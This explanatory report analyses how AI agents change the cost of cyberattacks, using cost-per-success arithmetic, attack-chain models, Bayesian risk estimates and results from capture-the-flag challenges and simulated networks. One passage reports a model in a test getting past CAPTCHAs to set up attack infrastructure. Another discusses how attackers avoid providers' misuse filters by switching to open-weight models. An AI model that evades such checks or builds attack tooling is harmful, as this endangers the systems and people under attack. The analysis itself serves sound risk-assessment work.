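Kwa and colleagues tested whether AI models do better on such neat tasks. They scored their tasks on 16 features that make work "messier", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks that take people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback on whether a solution was right, or when they had to find information without being pointed to it. The horizon measured on CTF challenges is therefore probably longer than the horizon for messier attack work. However,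 performance on the messier tasks improved at a similar rate, so models may become able to do messy tasks some months after neat tasks of the same length.

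## What does an attack cost when an AI agent does the work?

AI providers charge for every run of an agent, so researchers know exactly how much they spent on the model. An attack costs more than the price of a single run, because some runs fail and people have to set up the agent and check its work.

### From the price of a run to the price of a success

Cost per success is the total spending on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, its expected value is:

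**expected cost per success = c ÷ p**

The attacker always pays for the first attempt. That attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and the attacker then pays for a second. Both fail with probability (1 − p)², and the attacker then pays for a third, and so on. The expected cost is therefore c × (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …), which equals c ÷ p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to compare language models on mathematics and knowledge questions. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful if an agent fails because it never thinks of the right approach. If p is zero, the expected cost is infinite. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, or they won't know when to stop paying.

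The number of attempts an attacker needs also varies widely around the average. At a 1% success rate, a success takes 100 attempts on average, but an attacker who can afford only 100 has a 37% chance of failing every time.

### "Solved at least once"

Developers often count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists several examples. OpenAI allows 16 attempts at each of its simulated networks, and Anthropic allows eight in a benchmark of flawed cryptocurrency programs. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which can be high even when each success is expensive:

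| Success rate per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts | Solved at least once in 200 attempts | Cost per success at $5 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% | $10 |
| 10% | 81% | Over 99% | $50 |
| 5% | 56% | Over 99% | $100 |
| 1% | 15% | 87% | $500 |

With 200 attempts, even the weakest of these agents will probably solve the task, but each success costs 100 times as much as one attempt.

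Outside benchmarks, too, higher spending can look like greater ability. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline. Anthropic had by then offered up to $100 million in model use to companies that would check their software with Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

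### Counting only the run that worked

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. The search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug, cost under $50, but the researchers warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

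If the searcher wanted only that bug, it cost almost $20,000. But the runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 and all were equally useful, each cost about $500. So the cost per success for the same search can be $50, $500 or $20,000, depending on what counts as a success and whether the figure includes the other runs.

In another test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, or about $2,000 per exploit. Because there were only two successes, that estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly $550 to $16,500. The exploits worked only in a test version without some of the browser's normal protections, so a usable attack would have cost more.

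### Adding people to the bill

Human time can easily cost more than the model. While Anthropic's researchers were confirming and reporting the first Firefox bug, the model found another fifty inputs that crashed the browser. A fuller formula is:

**cost per success = (model cost + human cost per attempt) ÷ p + set-up cost ÷ number of successes**

Suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, so the model costs $5 per success. If a worker who earns $100 an hour spends 15 minutes supervising and checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $67.50. If set-up takes another 20 hours of the worker's time, an attacker who gets ten successes pays $267.50 for each, while one who gets a thousand pays $69.50. An agent that is expensive to set up therefore benefits attackers with many similar targets the most.

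Checking whether a suspected bug is real costs less when software can do it. For flaws that corrupt a program's memory, a standard tool reliably separates real errors from false ones, and all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, were real. Carlini and colleagues had no equally reliable tool for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

### Nine websites for a few dollars

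The security company Wiz worked with Irregular to build ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents. Their *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine of them. Counting failed runs, six cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10. On those three, the agents succeeded in 30–60% of runs, at around $2 per run. No run solved the tenth, so more attempts might only have increased the cost.

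These figures exclude the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying someone to work with it. They also come from challenges that an experienced penetration tester had already solved to make sure they were fair, whereas a real attacker may pay to search a website that has no usable flaw.

In *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, Goldman (2026) compares total model costs of under $50 with "close to $100,000" for human researchers, which implies a ratio of about 2,000. The human figure appears to come from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The published bounties for eight of the challenges add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the one the agents failed.

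A bounty depends partly on how much damage a flaw could do, so it is a poor measure of the labour needed to find the flaw. One challenge with a $5,000 bounty involved a folder left open to the internet, which an experienced tester would find quickly. If that took 15 minutes at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $25. An agent that costs $1 to $10 would then reduce the cost by a factor of 2.5 to 25, compared with 500 to 5,000 if the bounty is the baseline. The $25 estimate is too low in one respect, because it leaves out the many unpaid hours bounty hunters spend finding nothing.

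In a second test, the agents received only the domain that hosted all the challenges and had to choose where to look. They found fewer flags, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Wiz Research and Irregular attribute this to agents jumping between sites without following up promising leads. The cost increase understates the difficulty because it excludes the flags the agents could no longer find.

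The companies also tried an agent on a real security incident. The agent searched only the three directories people had given it and found nothing in about an hour. A human investigator who had watched it fail searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. This is only one case, but it shows that an attacker can pay for an agent's work and get nothing if the agent has a poor starting point.

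### RAND's retest and the missing baseline

The agents in RAND's retest solved all the challenges from its human trial for less than $20 in model charges, but that figure leaves out the time people spent watching and restarting the agents. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, gave it little guidance and intervened mainly when a process froze. Even so, one hour of supervision at $25 would have cost more than all the model charges combined.

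In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so its run took less time and money. The cost of that run therefore understates the cost of an attack from scratch. Researchers can prevent this by restoring the system to its original state before each run. Real attackers may benefit in the same way, though, if they find a system that an earlier intruder broke into and nobody fully repaired.

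The human baseline for the harder challenges is close to useless because almost nobody in the human trial solved them. Suppose 40 novices each spend eight hours on a challenge at $25 an hour, for a total of $8,000, and an agent solves it for $10. If two novices succeed, the human cost per success is $4,000 and the factor is 400. If one succeeds, the factor is 800. If nobody does, the factor is undefined because there are no successes to divide by.

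Researchers can still calculate a lower bound on the factor. As a rule of thumb, when none of n people succeeds, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 40 people that is 7.5%, so a success would cost at least about $2,700 and the factor would be at least 270. If 400 people had tried and failed, the bound would be 2,700 because the trial was larger, even though the AI would be no better.

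Erol and colleagues avoid the problem by using the cost of hiring a qualified expert, who they assume almost always succeeds. For a novice who couldn't hire an expert, reporting the success rates and the agent's cost separately is clearer than combining them into a single factor.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

Professional testers provide a more useful baseline because they usually find something. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten professionals with several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers tested two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, which ran several agents in parallel. One version used only GPT-5, and the other combined models from several companies.

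The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour and the mixed version cost $59. The average American penetration tester earns about $125,000 a year, or $60 an hour. The paper's summary mentions that ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and that some versions cost $18 an hour, but those results come from different versions. The mixed version came second overall, while the $18 version beat only five professionals.

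The agents ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten to match the time people had. If spending was steady and each professional worked ten hours, the costs compare as follows:

| | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional, at the average salary | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
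| Average professional, at the $2,000 the study paid | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

The factor is 1.3 when the mixed version is compared with the average salary, and almost 10 when the GPT-5 version is compared with what the study paid. Counting findings also treats easy and difficult ones alike. On the researchers' combined score for difficulty and severity, the GPT-5 version scored 53 points, the average professional 61 and the mixed version 95.

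None of these costs includes supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents constantly, ready to stop them if they endangered the network. If a professional had supervised them for ten hours at $60 an hour, both versions would have cost about $130 per finding, more than the average professional's cost per finding at a normal salary. A criminal would worry less about damage, but would still lose time on false leads. Only 55% of the GPT-5 version's findings were valid, compared with 82% of the mixed version's.

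Two other agents, including Claude Code, refused the task and found nothing, even though ARTEMIS got results with the same models. The cost of an attack therefore depends on both the model's price and the software around it.

For a longer attack, Bowley estimated in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that an agent costs more than a person. The estimate is based on AISI's results on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing multi-step attacks, where Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Bowley extrapolated from an older model to estimate a cost of about $880 per attempt, which gives $2,900–3,500 per success, compared with $1,750–2,625 for an expert working 14 hours.

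That conclusion is fragile. With AISI's later estimate of 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500–3,800, about the same as the agent. The agent's three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a cost per success from $13,000 down to $1,350. Bowley also assumes that the expert never fails.

### Why the figures go out of date

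The $2,000 cost of a Firefox exploit was out of date within about a month of publication. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits instead of two. According to Bowley, Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If both tests used the same number of tokens, the new one cost about $20,000, or $110 per exploit, which is about one-eighteenth of the earlier cost.

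Cheaper models can lower costs too. In CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, the head of AI at the security company XBOW says that users can now run mid-priced models long enough to outperform more expensive ones. Six months earlier, he says, such models would have got lost on long tasks. Suppose a leading model costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a cheaper one costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time. Each success then costs $25 with the leading model and $10 with the cheaper one. But if checking each attempt costs another $5, each success costs about $31 with the leading model and $60 with the cheaper one.

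Costs also depend on how much an agent may spend before the evaluator stops it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on difficult challenges, cost per success first falls and then rises as the limit increases. A very low limit stops almost every run before it can succeed, and a very high one pays for runs that have already gone wrong. An invented example shows the pattern:

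| Spending limit per attempt | Average spent | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| $5 | $4.60 | 20% | $23 |
| $20 | $14.60 | 45% | $32 |
| $100 | $56.10 | 50% | $112 |

Testing only the lowest or highest limit would overestimate the cost of the cheapest way to succeed by a factor of more than four. The best limit also varies by model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that newer models gain more from larger budgets and notes that falling token prices let more people afford those budgets. But newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so an old cost figure may occasionally be too low.

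### What a cost report should contain

Readers can update a cost figure only if they know how researchers calculated it. A report should give the model, the agent software, the date, the token prices and the spending limit per attempt. It should also give the number of attempts and failures, how the researchers confirmed successes, and the hours people spent on set-up, supervision and checking. AISI notes that some organisations now publish their limits, but not consistently.

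Suppose an agent made 50 attempts with a $20 limit on each, spent $700, succeeded six times and needed nine hours of human work. At $60 an hour for the human work, each success cost about $117 for the model and $90 for the people, or $207 in total. If token prices then fell by 90%, the total would drop only to about $102, because the human work would still cost $90. A report that gave only the $117 would lead readers to expect the cost of the attack to fall tenfold, when it would actually fall by about half.

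## How does a saving on one step become a saving on a whole attack?

Most tests measure how well AI does one kind of task, such as finding a vulnerability or writing malware. An attacker has to pay for every step, including those AI doesn't make cheaper, so the saving on a whole attack is usually much smaller than the largest saving on a single step.

### The combining rule

Suppose an attack costs C without AI, and step i accounts for a share wᵢ of that cost. The step then costs wᵢ × C. If AI makes it rᵢ times cheaper, it costs wᵢ × C ÷ rᵢ. Adding up all the steps gives the new total, and dividing the old total by the new one cancels C:

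**overall factor = 1 ÷ (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + … + wₙ/rₙ)**

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Here it is for an invented attack:

| Step | Cost without AI | Factor | Cost with AI | Share of new cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | $4,000 | 10 | $400 | 11% |
| Writing the exploit | $3,000 | 10 | $300 | 8% |
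| Moving through the network | $2,000 | 1 | $2,000 | 54% |
| Copying the files out | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 | 27% |
| Whole attack | $10,000 | 2.7 | $3,700 | 100% |

AI has made 70% of the work ten times cheaper, but the whole attack is only 2.7 times cheaper. Averaging the four factors, weighted by cost share, wrongly gives 7.3. Even if finding the weakness and writing the exploit became free, the attacker would still pay $3,000, so the attack would be only 3.3 times cheaper.

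If AI leaves a share u of the cost untouched, the whole attack can become at most 1/u times cheaper. With 10% untouched, that limit is ten times, however good AI gets at the rest. With 5% untouched, the rest would have to become 19 times cheaper for the whole attack to become ten times cheaper.

The last column of the table shows that moving through the network is now the bottleneck, having risen from 20% of the cost to 54%. A new model that made this step ten times cheaper would raise the overall saving from a factor of 2.7 to 5.3, whereas making finding a weakness another ten times cheaper would raise it only to 3.0.

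The cost estimates from Google's experts give a similar result. Rodriguez and colleagues asked them to price famous attacks, and weaponization and reconnaissance together made up about 55% of the cost on average. If AI cut the cost of both phases to a tenth, an attack with that average breakdown would still cost about half as much as before.

### Where the rule breaks down

The formula assumes that the attacker takes the same steps with and without AI. Suppose a criminal can get into a company with a custom exploit for $10,000 or by phishing (deceptive messages) for $12,000, so uses the exploit. AI then cuts the cost of phishing by a factor of six, to $2,000, and leaves the cost of exploits unchanged. The formula gives a factor of 1 for the exploit route. But the criminal will switch to phishing, so the cost of the attack falls from $10,000 to $2,000, and the true factor is 5.

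Steps can also run in parallel, in which case their costs still add up but their durations don't. Suppose one attacker spends 30 days on an exploit while another spends 20 days setting up servers, and the break-in then takes 5 days, for a total of 35 days. If AI cuts the exploit work to 3 days, server setup becomes the slower of the two parallel steps and the job takes 25 days. Labour falls by a factor of about 2, but calendar time falls by a factor of only 1.4.

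Attackers can reuse the work from some steps against many targets. If malware costs $20,000 to write and each target costs another $200, making the malware free reduces the cost of attacking one target by a factor of 101. For a campaign against 1,000 targets, the factor is only 1.1. A step's share of the total cost therefore depends on how often the attacker reuses the work.

A step that the attacker couldn't do before has no baseline cost, and so no share of the total. Murray and colleagues run into the same problem when they count attacks instead of dollars. In their example, amateurs attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Without AI, the number of such attackers is presumably zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. Someone has to estimate directly how many there would be with AI.

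Finally, the rule ignores what happens when a step fails. If a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, every later step affects what the earlier ones cost per success. With cost cᵢ and chance of success pᵢ for each step:

**cost per success = c₁/(p₁p₂…pₙ) + c₂/(p₂…pₙ) + … + cₙ/pₙ**

If an attack has three steps that each cost $1,000 and succeed half the time, and any failure sends the attacker back to the start, each completed attack takes an average of eight attempts at the first step, four at the second and two at the last. The total cost is $14,000. Making the last step ten times cheaper saves only $1,800, which reduces the total by a factor of 1.15. Making it certain to succeed halves the total, because the attacker no longer loses the earlier work when that step fails. An AI model that is reliable late in an attack can therefore save far more than the cost of the step it performs.

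### A basket of attacks

One attack is a poor guide to attacks in general, so Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks whose costs evaluators would estimate again as AI improves. The idea comes from economics, where statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods that a typical household buys.

To choose the contents, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. They settled on seven types of attack:

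- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service (overwhelming a website or network with traffic)
- man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications)
- SQL injection (slipping commands to a database through a web form)
- cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page that other people visit)
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't know about

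The selection of attacks for the basket favoured those that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense for deciding what to test, but it probably makes the average saving across the basket larger than the average across all attacks.

An inflation index also weights each good by how much households spend on it. The paper gives no such weights for the seven types, though they could matter a lot. If AI makes phishing ten times cheaper and leaves everything else unchanged, the basket becomes 3.6 times cheaper when phishing accounts for 80% of attackers' spending, but only 1.2 times cheaper when it accounts for 20%.

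For the next stage, bottleneck analysis, the researchers used threat intelligence from Google's security company Mandiant to list likely bottlenecks. Those for SQL injection, for example, include finding a vulnerable input field and getting commands past the website's firewall. The researchers then checked the approach by having experts estimate the costs of the thirteen famous attacks. Those attacks were unusually destructive, so their cost shares may not apply to an ordinary phishing campaign.

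| Part of the framework | How far the researchers took it |
|---|---|
| Basket of typical attacks | Chose seven types |
| Bottleneck analysis | Listed bottlenecks for six of the seven types and priced 13 past attacks |
| Tests aimed at the bottlenecks | Ran 50 CTF challenges and measured success rates |
| Time saved, skill needed and ease of repeating the attack | Proposed as measures, but reported no results |
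| Cost differential score | Proposed, with no formula or value |

The cost differential score would summarise how much a model could change the cost of attacks across the whole basket. Calculating it requires a cost-reduction factor for each step, but the researchers' tests produced only success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

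We can crudely estimate the saving from these rates by assuming that AI does the same percentage of the matching phase for free. With the experts' average cost shares, this cuts the cost of the whole attack by a factor of about 1.2. There is little reason to believe the assumption, because the model solved six of the ten easiest challenges and only five of the other 40, so it mostly did the work that costs people least. It also often made mistakes with commands and got stuck repeating small variations of the same idea, and an attacker would have to pay someone to notice and correct this.

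### Four factors multiplied together

SaferAI's models estimate the damage attackers do instead of what they spend. Each of the nine models covers one kind of attacker, target and method, and multiplies four quantities:

**expected annual loss = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack**

For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, Murray and colleagues start from 10 criminal groups that each attempt 200 attacks a year without useful AI. An attack succeeds 6.4% of the time, and each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

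The 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the success rates of nine steps, such as getting in (60%) and running malicious code (50%). The group must complete all nine, so small improvements to each step compound. If AI made every step 10% more likely to succeed than before, the whole attack would be 2.4 times as likely to succeed.

The team links these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences, with probabilities attached. The arrows start from AI's scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether AI can find, exploit or fix real flaws that companies once paid outsiders to report. Choosing a score changes the probabilities for each step, the number of attackers and the other quantities.

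A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a result. It repeats this 100,000 times. The table shows the most likely values for the small-business model, based on estimates from simulated experts, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
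|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Victims' recovery costs per year | $83 million | $77 million ($6 million–$1.4 billion) | $155 million ($22 million–$2.3 billion) |

Attacks appear less likely to succeed with AI than without it because the two sets of figures were calculated differently. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, while the figures with AI are the most common results of a simulation that includes the low ends of some very wide ranges, such as 18% to 93% for getting in. Multiplying the most likely value for each step, both with and without AI, gives a fairer comparison. The chance of success is then about 11% with the AI of October 2025 and 14% with AI that solves both benchmarks,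 or 1.7 and 2.2 times the baseline.

If each attempt cost the same as before, the attackers' cost per success would fall by those factors. However, the cost of an attempt is not one of the four quantities, so AI that halved it would affect the result only if the experts expected cheaper attacks to attract more groups or lead to more attempts.

The uncertainty is much larger than the estimated effect of AI. With the AI of October 2025, the expected total loss ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. These figures come from the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than the human panel.

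Across the nine models, the best AI of that time increased risk most for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts thought it could already help write personalised emails and research the recipients. None of the four quantities was consistently the main reason for higher risk, and the number of attacks per group was never the main reason. The simulated experts expected fear of the police and a lack of servers to keep that number down, even if AI did the technical work faster.

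### From a benchmark score to uplift

The weakest part of these models is the link between benchmark scores and attacks. Both benchmarks test technical skills, but the models use them to predict everything else too:

| Quantity | Benchmark | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | BountyBench | Its tasks include exploiting software that faces the internet |
| Spreading through the network | Cybench | Neither is ideal, but a few tasks involve several servers |
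| Getting the victim to pay | Cybench | Neither is ideal, but good encryption may help in negotiations |
| Size of the ransom | Cybench | Probably only weakly related to either |
| Number of criminal groups | BountyBench | Its tasks resemble the early steps, which may limit who attempts an attack |

Some of the human experts doubted that technical skill determines the number of groups at all. They said the hardest part of joining the ransomware business is getting an established gang to accept you. The gang LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Coding benchmarks can't measure whether AI helps newcomers gain that acceptance.

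The team also has to describe each AI model by the hardest task it can solve, which is difficult when a model fails easy tasks and solves hard ones. On BountyBench, the best agent they knew of had found five of 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. It had found only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. Language models ranked the flaws by difficulty, and one human expert checked part of the ranking.

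Three ways of converting the Cybench scores gave almost the same answer, which is reassuring. But the human panel considered only five tasks from each benchmark, while the simulated experts considered ten. As a result, in the human version of the model, the AI counted as able to solve a task that took the fastest human team 11 minutes, while in the simulated version the same AI counted as able to solve one that took 43 minutes. Part of the gap between two estimates can therefore come from which tasks the researchers asked about.

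Murray and colleagues would prefer to measure uplift directly in trials, but they point out that nobody can recruit a leading state's hackers for an experiment or test an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

### A phishing network without numbers

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a Bayesian network for phishing. Its one outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email, and the variables that lead to it include how well AI writes, how good the company's email filter is and how quickly defenders adapt. The researchers use the network to illustrate the method, not to estimate a risk.

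Two of the findings they collected show how such a network would work. Heiding and colleagues (2024) found that 54% of people clicked on links in emails that AI had researched and written, about the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

Suppose a company's filter stops half of all phishing emails. Then 6% of ordinary phishing emails lead to a click, compared with 27% of AI-written ones. If the company switches to a filter that detects phishing as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet does, only about 1.5% of the AI-written emails lead to a click. A model that included only the attacker's side would leave out this drop.

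That calculation assumes that emails that get past the filter are no more convincing than the rest. If the best-written emails fool both the filter and the reader, more than 1.5% will succeed. In a Bayesian network, researchers can represent this by drawing arrows from writing quality to both filtering and clicking. They then need a probability for each combination, and there usually isn't enough data to estimate them all.

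Jackson and colleagues also value these networks for letting analysts reason backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. SaferAI's networks don't fully support this because the team asked only for the chance of each step given success in the previous one, to keep the number of questions manageable. Those answers are enough to calculate the chance of a whole attack, but not, for example, how success in one step changes the chances of success in another.

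The Berkeley researchers found plenty of evidence about phishing but concluded that there is still no standard method for turning AI test results into probabilities. SaferAI had to rely on expert judgement for the same step. Publishing a network without numbers avoids false precision, but leaves no estimates to compare with later events.

### When more detail helps

Splitting an estimate into parts helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Suppose an expert can estimate the annual loss from an attack to within a factor of 10. If a model multiplies four quantities, each known to within a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, the result is accurate to within a factor of about 4. With twelve such quantities, the factor is about 11, which is no better than the original guess. The combined error grows even faster if the individual errors are all in the same direction,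 for instance because every expert overrates AI.

In SaferAI's ransomware model, the figure of 10 criminal groups is the product of several guesses. The team began with about 700 partners of ransomware gangs and assumed that roughly a third were groups of about the right size. It assumed that 40% of these groups attack businesses of the size being modelled, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in by exploiting a vulnerability. For the share that steal and encrypt data, the team found published figures from 30% to 96%, partly because the sources counted different things. Using 96% would have more than doubled both the number of groups and the expected loss.

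But because the team wrote down every assumption, others can challenge that 40% without rejecting the whole model. They can also check the model against outside data. The baseline implies that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransom a year, or roughly $600 million across all the ransomware criminals the team assumed to exist. That is fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The check is useful, but it can't confirm the individual numbers, because half as many groups with twice the success rate would give the same total. It also doesn't test the estimates of what AI changes.

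Because costs add up instead of multiplying, some steps are more worth estimating in detail than others. In the $10,000 example, if AI made finding a weakness 20 times cheaper instead of 10, the overall factor would rise only from 2.7 to 2.9. If that saving stayed at 10 but AI also halved the cost of moving through the network, the overall factor would rise from 2.7 to 3.7. Rodriguez and colleagues note that most evaluations concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect steps such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. As AI makes the well-tested steps cheaper, the cost of a whole attack depends more on the neglected ones.

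## Do savings measured in tests carry over to real attacks?

A criminal who wants money from a company has to choose the company, avoid its security staff, collect the payment and stay out of prison. Most tests leave all of this out. Researchers give the agent a target, and the test ends when the agent captures a flag or controls the network.

If AI doesn't reduce an attacker's costs outside the test, those costs limit the overall saving. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a break-in from $5,000 to $200 in a test, a factor of 25. If the attacker also spends $2,000 on things the test leaves out, with or without AI, the total falls from $7,000 to $2,200, a factor of only about 3.2.

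### What the tests leave out

AI seems to reduce the work of finding easy targets. In *CTO at NCSC Summary*, Whitehouse (2026), chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes recent intrusions that various groups ran with AI agents as fast and large in scale, but based on simple, well-understood weaknesses. There is less evidence that AI decides which victims are worth the effort. People still set the objectives in the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*.

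AI can also do some of the work of setting up an attack's infrastructure. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that during a test at AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six companies that provide domain names or tunnelling, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Along the way it got past four CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated users. It used tunnelling to put its attack tools online, but the attack failed because of a configuration mistake, and AISI's security monitoring noticed the traffic. An attacker would otherwise have to do this work or pay someone for it, but nobody measured how much time the model saved.

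There is little evidence on staying undetected. *StealthBench* (2026) tests whether language models can judge how stealthily an agent has behaved, but its dataset contains only 11 recorded runs. It has not yet tested whether commercial security products notice the same mistakes.

CTF challenges and cyber ranges don't measure the cost of turning access into money. AI could plausibly help sort stolen files or write to victims, but that would not get a newcomer accepted by an established ransomware gang, which some of SaferAI's experts considered the hardest part of joining the business.

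The risk of arrest is also a cost, even though the criminal spends no money on it. If an attack carries a 1% chance of arrest and the criminal would pay $500,000 to avoid prison, the risk adds $5,000 per attack. AI might lower the risk by reducing the number of accomplices who could talk to the police. It might also raise the risk, because an AI provider can keep records of what its customers ask for. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

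Attackers also have to deal with providers' safeguards, which many tests remove. AISI runs its cyber tests with providers' misuse filters switched off to measure the most a model can do. Attackers without that access can spend time trying to get round the filters, or they can use an open-weight model, which runs on the user's own machines. Defenders have run into the filters too. The IT services company Conscia reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, switched to an open-weight model while investigating a break-in because commercial models' filters blocked its requests. Since attackers can also switch, safeguards can't add more to the cost of an attack than the extra cost of using the best open-weight model, if that model can do the job at all.

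### AISI's simulated networks

Cyber ranges include at least one thing that CTF challenges lack, which is the need to complete many different steps in order. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. One, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network. The other, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Later tests added newer models:

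| Model | Token limit | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts | Never finished |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | 100 million | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

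On Cooling Tower, the most recent of the original seven models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

Counting steps made those models look closer to finishing than they were. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. The remaining ten steps would therefore take the expert an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for each of the first 22.

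Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved progress by up to 59%. An attacker needs money but no particular skill to get this improvement. However, progress grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in spending added roughly the same number of steps, about six for Opus 4.6. At that rate, finishing the attack by buying more tokens would have been very expensive, and using a better model was cheaper.

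Both networks were easy targets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that they had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The attacker also started with access to the network. A low cost per success on these ranges is therefore good evidence only about small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access.

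AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planned route to the goal. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

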